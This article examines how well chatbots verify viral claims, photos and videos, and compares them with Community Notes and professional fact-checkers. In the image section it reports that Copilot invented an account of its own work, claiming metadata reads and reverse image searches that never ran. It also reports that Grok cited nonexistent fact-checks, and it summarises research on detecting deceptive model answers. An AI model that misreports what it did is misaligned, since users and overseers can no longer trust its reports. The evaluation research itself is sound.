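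The companies objected to Full Fact's choice of models and interfaces. Full Fact responded that it can't tell which versions people are using, so it sampled three Gemini models. It did not specify exact versions of ChatGPT 5 or Grok 4. X did not respond to Full Fact's request for comment.

The objections are a good reason not to treat the error count as typical of the consumer products. They matter less for the comparison between the two stages, which used the same kind of access, unless a company updated its model in between. Google's retest covered only the second stage.

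Fact-checks can reach chatbot users quickly. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* analyzes Grok replies that mention Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service. Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on February 27, 2026, the day before the US and Israel attacked Iran, then 147 times on the first day of the war and 214 times on the second. By the ceasefire on April 8, the total was 560, in 17 languages. Many of the replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab. Posts about the strike falsely claimed that genuine footage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh began tracing the footage within hours, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings.

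This is good evidence that Grok used Factnameh's work, but it does not show how often Grok was right. The analysis covers only replies that mention Factnameh, so it leaves out every case in which Grok missed a relevant fact-check. Grok may have missed some because it couldn't access them. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organizations blocked the programs AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

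True claims usually have no published fact-check for a chatbot to repeat. Wack and Warren found that 51.4% of Grok's verdicts on the posts people asked about were "true", compared with 8.0% of verdicts in a collection of 118,112 professionally checked claims. The first figure counts Grok's answers, and the share of posts that were actually true may differ. Still, an evaluator who builds a before-and-after test on published fact-checks will learn little about how chatbots handle true reports. For those, the evaluator can use the first reliable news report or official confirmation to separate "before" from "after".

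### Scoring chatbots against one another

If Grok calls a photo genuine and Perplexity calls it fake, one of them must be wrong. *Peer prediction* tries to get more out of such comparisons by rewarding an answer that helps predict what others will answer. Economists developed it to encourage honest reports when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely chatbot B is to give the answer it gave, first without seeing chatbot A's answer and then after reading it:

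A's score = ln(probability after reading A) − ln(probability before)

Suppose B answered "fake", and A's answer raises the expert's estimate of the probability that B gave that answer from 50% to 80%. A then scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If A's answer is too vague to change the estimate, A scores zero.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on about 37,000 questions with known answers, using the answers only to check the results. Larger models, which generally give better answers, received higher scores, and the method could detect deceptive answers even when the expert was over 100 times smaller than the models it was scoring. They prove that honest answers are each participant's best strategy as long as the others are honest too, assuming that each has private information and all share the same background expectations. They also show that a large and varied group can make up for differences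 in these expectations.

The proof concerns honesty, and an honest answer can still repeat a false report. Suppose three chatbots read the same mistaken article and call the airport video real, while a fourth traces the video and correctly calls it fake. If the expert again raises its probability for whichever answer it has just read from 50% to 80%, it leaves 20% for the opposite answer. Each mistaken chatbot then averages about 0.01, because its two agreements almost exactly offset its one disagreement. The correct chatbot scores lowest, with ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 against each of the others.

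Mistakes that chatbots take from shared sources do not cancel out over many claims, as independent mistakes would tend to. The proof does not cover participants who coordinate their answers, and chatbots that read the same article can produce much the same pattern without coordinating. Before giving any weight to agreement, an evaluator should trace the saved sources back to the original post or report and compare only pairs of chatbots that relied on different originals. There may be few such pairs in the first hour of a story.

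## Testing judgments about images and video

Someone who shows a chatbot a photo and asks "Is this real?" could be asking any of four questions:

- Did anyone generate it with AI or alter it?
- Where and when did someone take it?
- Who took it, and who published it first?
- Does it show what the caption says?

The second and third questions concern *provenance*, meaning who made an image or video, where and when they made it, and where it was first published. A photo can pass one question and fail another. In April 2020, for example, people shared genuine photos of body bags in Ecuador as pictures of COVID-19 victims in New York hospitals. *Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata for Media Relevance Assessment* (Peterka and Bohacek, 2025) gives this example and cites 2024 research on online misinformation that includes images. Over 40% of that misinformation used pictures out of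 context or with a false attribution, while about 30% used AI-generated media. The AI share has probably grown since then, but a test made up only of AI fakes would still leave out a very common kind of deception.

### How chatbots look for a picture's origin

Reverse image search tools such as Google's and TinEye turn a picture's colors, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and look for matching fingerprints in a database. Most of the chatbots that the Tow Center tested in August 2025 instead described the picture in words and searched the web for the description, which is less precise, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. One ChatGPT model, o4-mini-high, mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because the words "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fit both.

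Grok made a similar mistake with an Associated Press photo of people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, on October 30, 2024. Google's reverse image search found news articles that had published the photo with the photographer's name. Grok reasoned from what it could see:

1. The license plates, buildings and floodwater suggested a flood in Europe.
2. One person's shirt read "Venice Beach", which Grok treated as a clue to the location.
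3. That left Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy.
4. Only Italy fitted the European clues, so Grok answered "floods in Venice, Italy".

The last two steps are reasonable if you accept the second, so the explanation could easily convince a reader who didn't know the photo. Perplexity used much the same clues but wasn't misled by the shirt, and found the right city, date and photographer. This photo was the only one of the ten tested that it fully identified.

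The Tow Center gave seven chatbots (counting two versions of ChatGPT separately) ten genuine photos by photojournalists, and asked whether each was real, who took it, where and when. Only 14 of the 280 answers, or 5%, had the place, date and photographer all correct. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers correct. Every chatbot called at least one of the photos AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. Some verdicts changed when the researchers uploaded a screenshot instead of the downloaded file.

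Copilot went further and made up an investigation of a photo that showed an earthquake in Myanmar. It claimed to have read the photo's metadata and run three reverse image searches, and concluded that a John Smith had taken the photo at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The file was a screenshot and didn't contain the metadata Copilot described. An evaluator should therefore use the product's records, not the chatbot's own account, to check which searches ran.

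The 5% figure is out of date, since newer models have replaced all the ones tested, and even GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a true reverse image search. The test also contained no fakes, so a chatbot that called every picture genuine would have scored 100% on whether the photos were real.

### Why "no match found" does not mean "fake"

GPT-5 called a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because it had found no copy in reputable outlets, and such a striking scene "would likely appear in press coverage". That argument works only if the search would have found the photo had it been genuine. Suppose half of the photos people ask about are genuine, and reputable outlets never publish the fakes. The table uses invented figures for the share of genuine photos that each search misses, and shows how much evidence a failed search provides that a photo is fake.

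| Photo and search method | Genuine photos the search misses | Chance that a photo with no match is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Week-old press photo, matching pixels | 10% | 91% |
| Week-old press photo, searching for a description | 80% | 56% |
| Eyewitness photo posted ten minutes ago, either method | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the search leaves the chance at the 50% the evaluator started with. A chatbot that treats a failed search as proof that footage is fake will therefore reject genuine eyewitness footage in the first minutes of a story, when few other sources exist.

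Finding an older copy of a video can be much more informative than finding none. If a copy was online in 2020, the video can't show today's fire. Finding no older copy is some evidence that the footage is new, but it doesn't show that the footage is real, because a new fake has no older copy either.

In October 2025, Grok misdated aerial footage that the news channel MSNBC had shown of a "No Kings" protest in Boston against the Trump administration. Some X users said the footage came from the Women's March of January 2017, and Grok repeatedly agreed, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025). Grok cited fact-checks that did not exist and a Community Note that was only a draft. An AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had written the draft, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). X never approved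 it for public display, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

Grok gave the right year two days later, and the AI account eventually corrected its note. People could have checked the date sooner by running reverse image searches, which found no copy of the footage from before October 2025, or by comparing it with videos of the 2017 march, which show a different amount of foliage on the trees.

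This was a false denial, but a test of only whether the footage was AI-generated would have missed it. Grok and the draft note were also not independent sources, because Grok was relying on the note.

### Finding the location of an unpublished photo

Unlike matching pixels, reasoning from visible clues can work on a picture nobody has published. In the Tow Center's test, most of the models read an out-of-focus sign in a photo of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact location.

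Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, used its own holiday photos to test how well AI models identify where a photo was taken. Its first trial, in June 2025, ran 500 tests on 25 photos. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that the second trial, two months later, dropped five photos that Bellingcat had since published. In that trial, Bellingcat scored 24 models from 0 for no attempt to 10 for an accurate and specific location.

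Google's AI Mode did best, while GPT-5 did worse than the older o4-mini-high. One photo showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel near the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Only AI Mode named the town. Most of the older models chose the right country, but many picked Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. GPT-5's Thinking and Pro versions chose France.

The ranking is out of date, but the use of private photos is worth copying because a chatbot can't look up the answer. The scoring is less suitable for breaking news, because a model that names the wrong country scores at least as high as one that answers "I don't know". The rule that penalizes wrong verdicts would also work for wrong locations.

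### Recognizing generated and altered images

Chatbots have failed to recognize images made with their own company's tools. *AI's blind spot*, an AFP report by Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025), describes a Gemini-made picture of a torchlit protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Both Gemini and Copilot called it genuine. Google's AI Mode made the same mistake with a picture that supposedly showed Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. AFP found the web developer who had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator.

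NewsGuard tested video more systematically in *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026). Its analysts made 20 videos of false claims with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and removed the visible watermark with a free tool. They asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. Grok failed in 95% of the tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. With the watermark left in, the failure rates fell to 30%, 7.5% and zero. Grok described one watermarked video as a report from "Sora News", which does not exist.

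These results are good evidence that the chatbots relied heavily on the visible watermark. But the test included no genuine videos, so it couldn't measure how often the chatbots mistake real footage for AI-generated footage. NewsGuard also counted declining to answer as a failure. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, so ChatGPT's most honest reply would have been to say so. The chatbots disclosed such a limitation in only 2.5% to 13% of tests.

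Newer models still make these mistakes. In September 2026, Novak asked chatbots about an AI-made picture of the president kissing an assistant (*That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, 2026). Claude leaned towards calling it real, citing the consistent lighting and correct hands, and ChatGPT and Copilot answered similarly. Early image generators often got hands wrong, so correct hands used to suggest that a photo was genuine, but they are no longer much evidence of that.

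Later that month, someone altered a photo of a White House dinner so that Elon Musk seemed to balance silverware on his finger. Novak's *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass* (2026) reported that Grok had labeled the image real within a day. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Copilot answered that the evidence was insufficient. If Getty's original photo was already public when Copilot answered, its reply was too cautious.

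### A test with both fakes and genuine photos

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about recent models. It contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photos of similar subjects. The models saw only the image, could not search the web, and had to answer "real" or "AI". The last column of the table applies each model's results to a hypothetical set of images in which only 10% are AI-made.

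| Model | AI images caught | Genuine photos wrongly flagged | Share of "AI" verdicts that would be right if 10% of images were AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.5% | 1.4% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 72% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 57.3% | 5.8% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5% | 12.4% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 61.5% | 16.6% | 29% |

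MiniMax-M3 caught the most AI images of these seven models, but most of its "AI" verdicts would be wrong if genuine photos were much more common than fakes. Gemini's "AI" verdicts would be far more reliable, but it judged 40% of the AI images to be real, so its "real" verdicts give much weaker assurance.

Yu and colleagues tested 126 of the AI images both as they had appeared online and cropped to remove the surrounding text and buttons. GPT-5.6-sol detected 62% of the uncropped images and 34% of the crops. It rejected a fake train picture when the Sora watermark was visible, but accepted the crop as plausible news footage. A caption can also give the model a legitimate reason to reject an image, since it may describe an event that the model knows didn't happen that way. Evaluators should therefore upload what a user would upload, and record whether that was the whole post or only the picture.

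Small edits were especially hard to catch. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photo, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 systems tested, including specialized detectors, both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. In 17 of the study's 20 such pairs, most systems accepted both pictures.

These figures probably underestimate what a chatbot can do with web search and more time to reason. But some models may have seen the images or their debunkings in training, which would make the test easier than judging new images during breaking news.

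*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how searching affects judgments about whether the situation in an image is factual, not whether AI made the image. Some of the AI-generated images show things that really happened, so an AI-generated image is not necessarily false. Of the 1,527 test images, 377 showed true situations and 1,150 showed false ones.

Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 97% of the false images but only 29% of the true ones. GPT-5.5 identified 72% of the false images and 80% of the true ones. Because three-quarters of the images were false, Gemini would have the higher overall accuracy, at about 80% to GPT-5.5's 74%. When the rates for false and true images are averaged with equal weight, GPT-5.5 scores higher, at 76% to Gemini's 63%.

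Search and image-inspection tools raised GPT-5.5's average score to only 78%. But the share of its answers that met a strict standard for sufficient evidence rose from 4% to 50%, so scoring only the verdict would have missed most of the improvement. The test had no "not yet verifiable" option, so it doesn't measure whether a model withholds judgment when the evidence is insufficient.

### Detection tools and disagreement over "AI-generated"

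Evaluators can't simply treat the results from specialized detectors as the correct answers. For *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), NewsGuard took 15 genuine images of the Iran war and used AI to make two edited copies of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the heavy edit changed the image's meaning, for example by making a ship appear to sink.

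| Tool | Genuine images called AI | Light edits called AI | Heavy edits called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |

(NewsGuard gives two conflicting figures for Hive's heavy edits, nine of 15 and 73%.)

The two tools that accepted every genuine image also missed more of the heavy edits than the other tools did. Because the test included only 15 genuine images, a tool with a perfect score on them could still have a true error rate on genuine images as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. The light edits have no single right answer, because the companies disagree about how much AI editing makes a picture "AI-generated". An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking instead whether anyone altered the picture and whether the alteration changes what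 it appears to show.

The distinction also matters outside tests. When Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video from a café to disprove rumors of his death, X users shared a Hive result that gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated. Comparison with other images of the café confirmed that it was authentic. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background and caused the false result.

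### What credentials and watermarks can establish

Some files carry marks that identify the tool that made them. C2PA, the standard behind "Content Credentials", attaches a signed record that can include the file's maker, date and later edits. Google's SynthID hides a watermark in the picture itself. According to OpenAI, the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, but the C2PA record can hold more information.

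OpenAI began adding C2PA records to its images in 2024. According to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company introduced SynthID marks and a public checking tool for images in May 2026, added audio in July, and began extending the work to text in the European Union in October. OpenAI notes that the checker finds a mark only if OpenAI's tools processed the file and the mark is still there.

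A missing mark doesn't show that a picture is genuine, because another company's tool may have made it or somebody may have removed the record. Gemini handled this well when Novak asked about the picture of Trump and his assistant, replying that it had no SynthID watermark but might still be AI-generated. In NewsGuard's test, Gemini recognized all five images made by Google's generator, even without the visible watermark. Google says Gemini can check for SynthID, which probably explains why it did so much better on these images than on Sora videos.

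An AI watermark doesn't show that a scene is invented, either. On November 28, 2026, US congressman Ro Khanna posted a photo of himself watching football with his father. OpenAI's checker found a SynthID mark, which showed only that an OpenAI tool had processed the file. Khanna said he had used AI to blur family photos in the room, and posted a version with those photos blocked out instead. The checker found no mark in that version, according to Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026).

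A missing C2PA provenance record doesn't count against a photo. In mid-2025, Peterka and Bohacek wrote that most online content had no such record, and they had to simulate records for their test because their news sources did not supply any. Even when given a place and date, GPT-4o correctly judged whether the date suited the article only 57% of the time, compared with 81% for the place. GPT-4o is an old model, and the human annotators who supplied the dates often got them wrong too.

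### A fair test set

A fair test needs several kinds of image, so that a system can't score well through a single habit, such as calling everything fake. The table gives the right answers once the facts are known.

| Picture | Generated or altered? | Place and date | Maker | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and new | No | Those of the event | Photographer | True |
| Genuine and old, with a false caption | No | Those of the earlier event | Original photographer | False |
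| Genuine, with a cosmetic edit | Altered, same meaning | Those of the event | Photographer, plus the editor | True |
| Edited to change its meaning | Altered, new meaning | Those of the original photo | Original photographer, plus the editor | False |
| Entirely generated, presented as a photo | Generated | None | Person who generated it | False |

The set should also include old photos with correct captions, or a chatbot could learn that finding an older copy always means the caption is false. The evaluator should pair each edited picture with its original and give credit only if the chatbot gets both right.

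The correct answers have to come from records of how each picture was made, since appearance is a poor guide. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults recognized images from AI models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Photographers at real events can supply new footage before they publish it. The evaluator should make the fakes with several companies' tools and keep them off the public web, to avoid spreading them and to prevent chatbots from finding the answers there.

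The test should include every picture twice, as the original file and as a smaller, recompressed copy like those shared in messaging apps. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that resizing and compression can make genuine images look AI-generated, and recompression may also remove a C2PA record. The evaluator should count the two copies as one picture when estimating how much of a result could be due to chance.

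Each question needs its own score:

- **Generation and alteration:** the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine pictures wrongly flagged, for each kind of picture.
- **Place and date:** whether the chatbot got the country, city and day right, with a deduction for wrong answers and none for declining.
- **Maker:** whether it named the right person or source, with the same deduction for inventing one.
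- **Caption:** the verdict, scored against both the evidence label at that moment and the outcome label.

The caption of a genuine new video may deserve a rating of "not yet verifiable" in the first minutes, even if the evaluator knows from the photographer that the caption is true. Scoring the caption and the footage separately would also give Gemini credit for rejecting the caption on Full Fact's market fire video, while marking it down for calling the footage AI-generated.

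Genuine new pictures should make up a large part of the set, because the best models rarely raise false alarms and a small sample can miss them. If a chatbot wrongly flags none of 100 genuine pictures, its actual false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

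## Comparing AI systems with human fact-checkers

A chatbot that judges 70% of new rumors correctly may be worse than a professional fact-checker but still better than anything else a reader can consult at the time. To find out, an evaluator needs to have people judge the same claims under the same conditions.

Human fact-checkers and AI systems normally work under very different conditions. Fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and most of those prove false. They phone witnesses, and their articles go through lengthy cross-checks and editorial oversight, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). A chatbot answers whatever anyone asks, usually within a minute, from what it can find online.

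In a fair comparison, human fact-checkers and the chatbot assess the same claims, with the same wording and images. They also have to answer at the same moment, because a fact-checker who publishes two days later has evidence that the chatbot lacked. A newsroom's silence about a rumor isn't counted as a mistake, so a chatbot's reply of "not yet verifiable" shouldn't be either.

A fact-checker who phones a witness may have good reason to call a claim true while its evidence label is still "not yet verifiable", because the label covers only public information. Scoring the verdict against that label would make it look like a lucky guess. The evaluator should record such private evidence and score those verdicts separately, or ask the fact-checkers to use only public sources.

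### How long human checks take

Professional fact-checks often appear days after a rumor does. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, followed 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumors about the 2022 US midterm elections on Twitter. Fact-checkers covered 63 of them, or 47%. The median wait for the first fact-check was four days, and for 32% of the checked rumors it was over a week. By the time the typical first fact-check appeared, users had written 79% of the posts about the rumor.

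How widely a rumor spread made little difference to whether fact-checkers covered it. They covered all nine rumors about statistically improbable results, but only six of the 32 about obstacles to voting. Wack and colleagues think this is because first-person accounts are harder to disprove than statistics.

Four days is probably too long an estimate for breaking news. The researchers counted only pages that used the term "fact-check" and appeared among Google's first ten results, so a news report that disproved a rumor on the rumor's first day did not count. Fact-checkers can also work faster in a crisis. ASL19's service Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations in the 40 days from February 28 to April 8, 2026, a little over two a day. Even at that pace, one organization can cover only a small selection of claims. The number of active fact-checking projects is also falling. *2026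 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437, down from 464 in 2024.

Community Notes are faster than that but still slow. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, studied notes from January 2023 to May 2025 and found a median wait of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note. The mean was 65.7 hours because some notes took extremely long. Bobek and colleagues found a wait of 21 hours for posts people had asked Grok about. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites earlier studies in which notes became visible only after about 80% of a post's engagement had occurred.

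Much of that time is spent rating notes. For health-related posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) found a median of 6.1 to 7.1 hours before anyone wrote a note, depending on the type of post, and another 6.4 to 7.3 hours before raters reached a verdict on it. Writing notes instantly would therefore remove only about half of the delay.

### Grok and Community Notes on the same posts

Wack and Warren compared Grok with Community Notes on 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. Only 968 of the posts (3.3%) received a displayed note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

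Volunteers had started writing notes much earlier. On the 4,565 posts that received a note, displayed or not, the median first note came half an hour after the first question, and 45.5% of first notes came before the question. An evaluator comparing judgments made at the same moment should therefore use the time a contributor wrote a note, not the time X displayed it. X publishes the data for both.

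| Type of check | Median delay | Counted from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's reply, 2026 | 59 seconds | The user's question | Wack and Warren |
| First note written, 2026 | 0.5 hours | First question to Grok | Wack and Warren |
| First displayed note, 2026 | 7.3 hours | First question to Grok | Wack and Warren |
| First helpful note, 2023–2025 | 15.3 hours | The post | Razuvayevskaya and colleagues |
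| First professional fact-check, 2022 | 4 days | The rumor's first appearance | Wack and colleagues |

Every delay in the table excludes claims that never received that kind of check. More than half of the election rumors were never fact-checked, so including the unchecked ones would make the median delay infinite.

Contributors can also write notes saying that a post is "not misleading", but X displays only notes that call a post potentially misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. X displayed none of them, although 60.6% of the ratings they received were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that criticized a post. A reader who sees no note therefore can't tell whether contributors confirmed the post, disagreed about it or never looked at it. An evaluator can still use the confirming notes to see how people judged true claims, because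 they are in X's public data.

When Grok gave a firm verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true, but those verdicts could be wrong. Wack and Warren checked a sample of the posts with Perplexity. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. The two systems may have made some of the same mistakes, so the agreement rates may understate Grok's error rate.

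Human contributors sometimes contradicted Grok. X displayed 171 notes on posts that Grok had judged true, and an AI model classified 98 of them as calling the post's central claim false. If those classifications are right, either Grok or the contributor was wrong in each case. An evaluator who treated Grok's verdicts as correct would count the contributor as wrong in all 98.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

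Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) compared professional fact-checkers with Grok and Perplexity, two AI systems that answer public questions on X. Their figures have changed since the first version of the paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, appeared in February. Wack and Warren give the main results of the September version, now titled *Fact-checking using AI*. In that version, three hired fact-checkers rated each post false, uncertain or true.

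| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for fact-checks, February to September 2025 | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In February, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 9.5 percentage points less often than they agreed with each other, a statistically significant gap. By September the gap was 1.4 points. The September figures are better evidence because they come from more posts. But with 188 posts, each percentage could still be off by up to about seven points, so Grok may agree with the fact-checkers somewhat less often, or slightly more often, than they agree with each other.

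The two bots often disagreed with each other. In the February version, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had judged. On another 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false, so at least one of them was wrong in each of those cases.

Agreement of 59.3% among professionals seems low, given that Lee and colleagues found Snopes and PolitiFact rarely contradicted each other. But those outlets chose the claims themselves and edited their verdicts before publication, whereas the newer study used posts that users had questioned. Such posts can mix a true fact with a misleading suggestion, and two careful people may disagree about whether weak evidence makes a claim "uncertain" or "false".

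Because of this disagreement, a chatbot's agreement with fact-checkers is a limited measure of its accuracy. Suppose two fact-checkers each judge 100 true-or-false claims, and each gets 80 right, with independent mistakes. Both are right on 64 claims and both are wrong on four, so they agree on 68. A chatbot that is right about all 100 would agree with each fact-checker on 80. A chatbot that always gives the first fact-checker's verdict would agree with the first on 100 and the second on 68, an average of 84. It would score higher on agreement than the perfect chatbot while getting 20 claims wrong. A real chatbot could come close to this result without copying verdicts if it relied on the same articles as one of the fact-checkers.

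Until a claim is settled, evaluators can reasonably measure a chatbot by its agreement with human fact-checkers. Once the outcome is known, they should score the chatbot and every fact-checker against it.

Renault and colleagues also tested whether AI fact-checks change what people believe. In their survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading one made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew which bot had answered, reactions to Grok, but not to Perplexity, divided along party lines. In an older experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that AI fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models have improved greatly since then, but a persuasive reply still does harm when its verdict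 is wrong, so an evaluator should not treat a change in belief as a measure of accuracy.

### The trial of AI-written notes

X lets developers' programs propose Community Notes, which allowed Li and Bakker (2026) to test AI and human fact-checking on a live platform. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, they ran such a program from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, then GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was warranted and wrote it. The program skipped 29.0% of the posts it received because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% because it had too little evidence. It published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts.

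They measured helpfulness, the score X uses to decide which notes to display. Notes score higher when they appeal to people who usually disagree with each other.

X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. But the AI program received a post only after enough users had flagged it, so where a post had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings, and X's formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. To reduce this effect, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest.

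This is good evidence that people with different politics accept AI-written notes at least as readily as human ones, but much weaker evidence about accuracy. Raters more often praised the AI notes for good sources (58.2%, compared with 51.2% for human notes) and for unbiased language. But among ratings that were less than fully favorable, they tagged the two kinds as "incorrect" about equally often, at 24.0% and 22.6%. Even that tag records a rater's opinion. Raters on both political sides may believe a false note and approve it. Accurate notes can also fail because one side dislikes them or too few people rate them.

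To measure accuracy, someone has to compare the notes with the evidence. *Needs More Ratings* cites a study in which medical professionals did this for notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 98% of them accurate. That is impressive, but vaccines have a great deal of published research behind them, which an hour-old rumor lacks.

The trial did not separate breaking news from other posts. Li and Bakker believe people are better equipped for rapidly changing events, while AI is good at quickly summarizing widely available information. Their results by subject are consistent with this. The AI notes had their largest advantages on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

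### When the human comparison is partly AI

Community Notes has since become a poor stand-in for human judgment, because AI now writes many of the notes. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), the team that runs the system reports that one AI program wrote 52% of the notes displayed on X in June 2026. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only human-written ones.

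That program, the Community Writer, drafts its notes with two versions of Grok. An evaluator who compares Grok with recent Community Notes is therefore partly comparing Grok with itself. Wack and Warren's data have less of this problem, because AI writers accounted for only about 18% of helpful notes in early January 2026, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. X marks AI-written notes on the page where contributors rate them, so evaluators can exclude them.

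Removing them does not leave a purely human group, because people who write notes use chatbots too. In Li and Bakker's trial, 2.6% of the human-written notes cited Grok. Fewer people may also be taking part. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou in which the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's arrival on X. That trend came from only three months of data, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

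For a clean comparison, the evaluator has to recruit fact-checkers, ask them to work without AI, and record which tools they used.

### How newsrooms word unconfirmed reports

Reporters covering a live event publish much sooner than fact-checkers, so they are often the better comparison for a chatbot in the first hour. When news agencies report something they have not confirmed, their standard practice is to name the source, as in "police said", or add that they could not independently verify the report. Not every newsroom is so careful, as the PHEME rumors showed.

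Attributed wording needs careful coding. A newsroom that writes "Police say a gunman is inside the station" is claiming only that the police said so. If they did, the sentence is true even if there was no gunman. An evaluator who codes it as a verdict of "true" on whether there was a gunman would then record an error the newsroom didn't make.

The same rule should apply to chatbots, but only when the reply makes clear whose claim it is. Grok often does not make this clear. In Wack and Warren's sample, it named a source or gave a link in 30.4% of its answers. In 59.8% it referred only to unnamed reports or searches, and in 9.8% it offered no evidence at all. A reader who sees "Reports say a gunman is inside the station" cannot tell who is reporting it.

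The coders should apply the same rules to every answer and, where possible, not know whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Otherwise they may judge "unconfirmed" to be prudent from a news agency but evasive from a chatbot.

### Comparing at equal time and equal coverage

Suppose users ask about 100 claims. A team of fact-checkers publishes verdicts on 30 of them by the next evening and gets 29 right. A chatbot gives a firm verdict on all 100 within a minute and gets 70 right. The table uses these invented figures to show how the gap between the team and the chatbot depends on what the evaluator compares.

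| Comparison | Fact-checkers right | Chatbot right |
|---|---|---|
| Everything each side answered | 29 of 30 (97%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| The team's 30 claims, with the chatbot's first answers | 29 of 30 (97%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| The team's 30 claims, with the chatbot asked again just before publication | 29 of 30 (97%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| The team's 30 claims and the chatbot's 30 most confident first answers | 29 of 30 (97%) | 28 of 30 (93%) |

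The gap falls from 27 points in the first row to seven in the third. Ten of the 27 points came from the team's choice of claims and another ten from its extra day. The chatbot has to answer before the team publishes because otherwise it could repeat the team's verdict.

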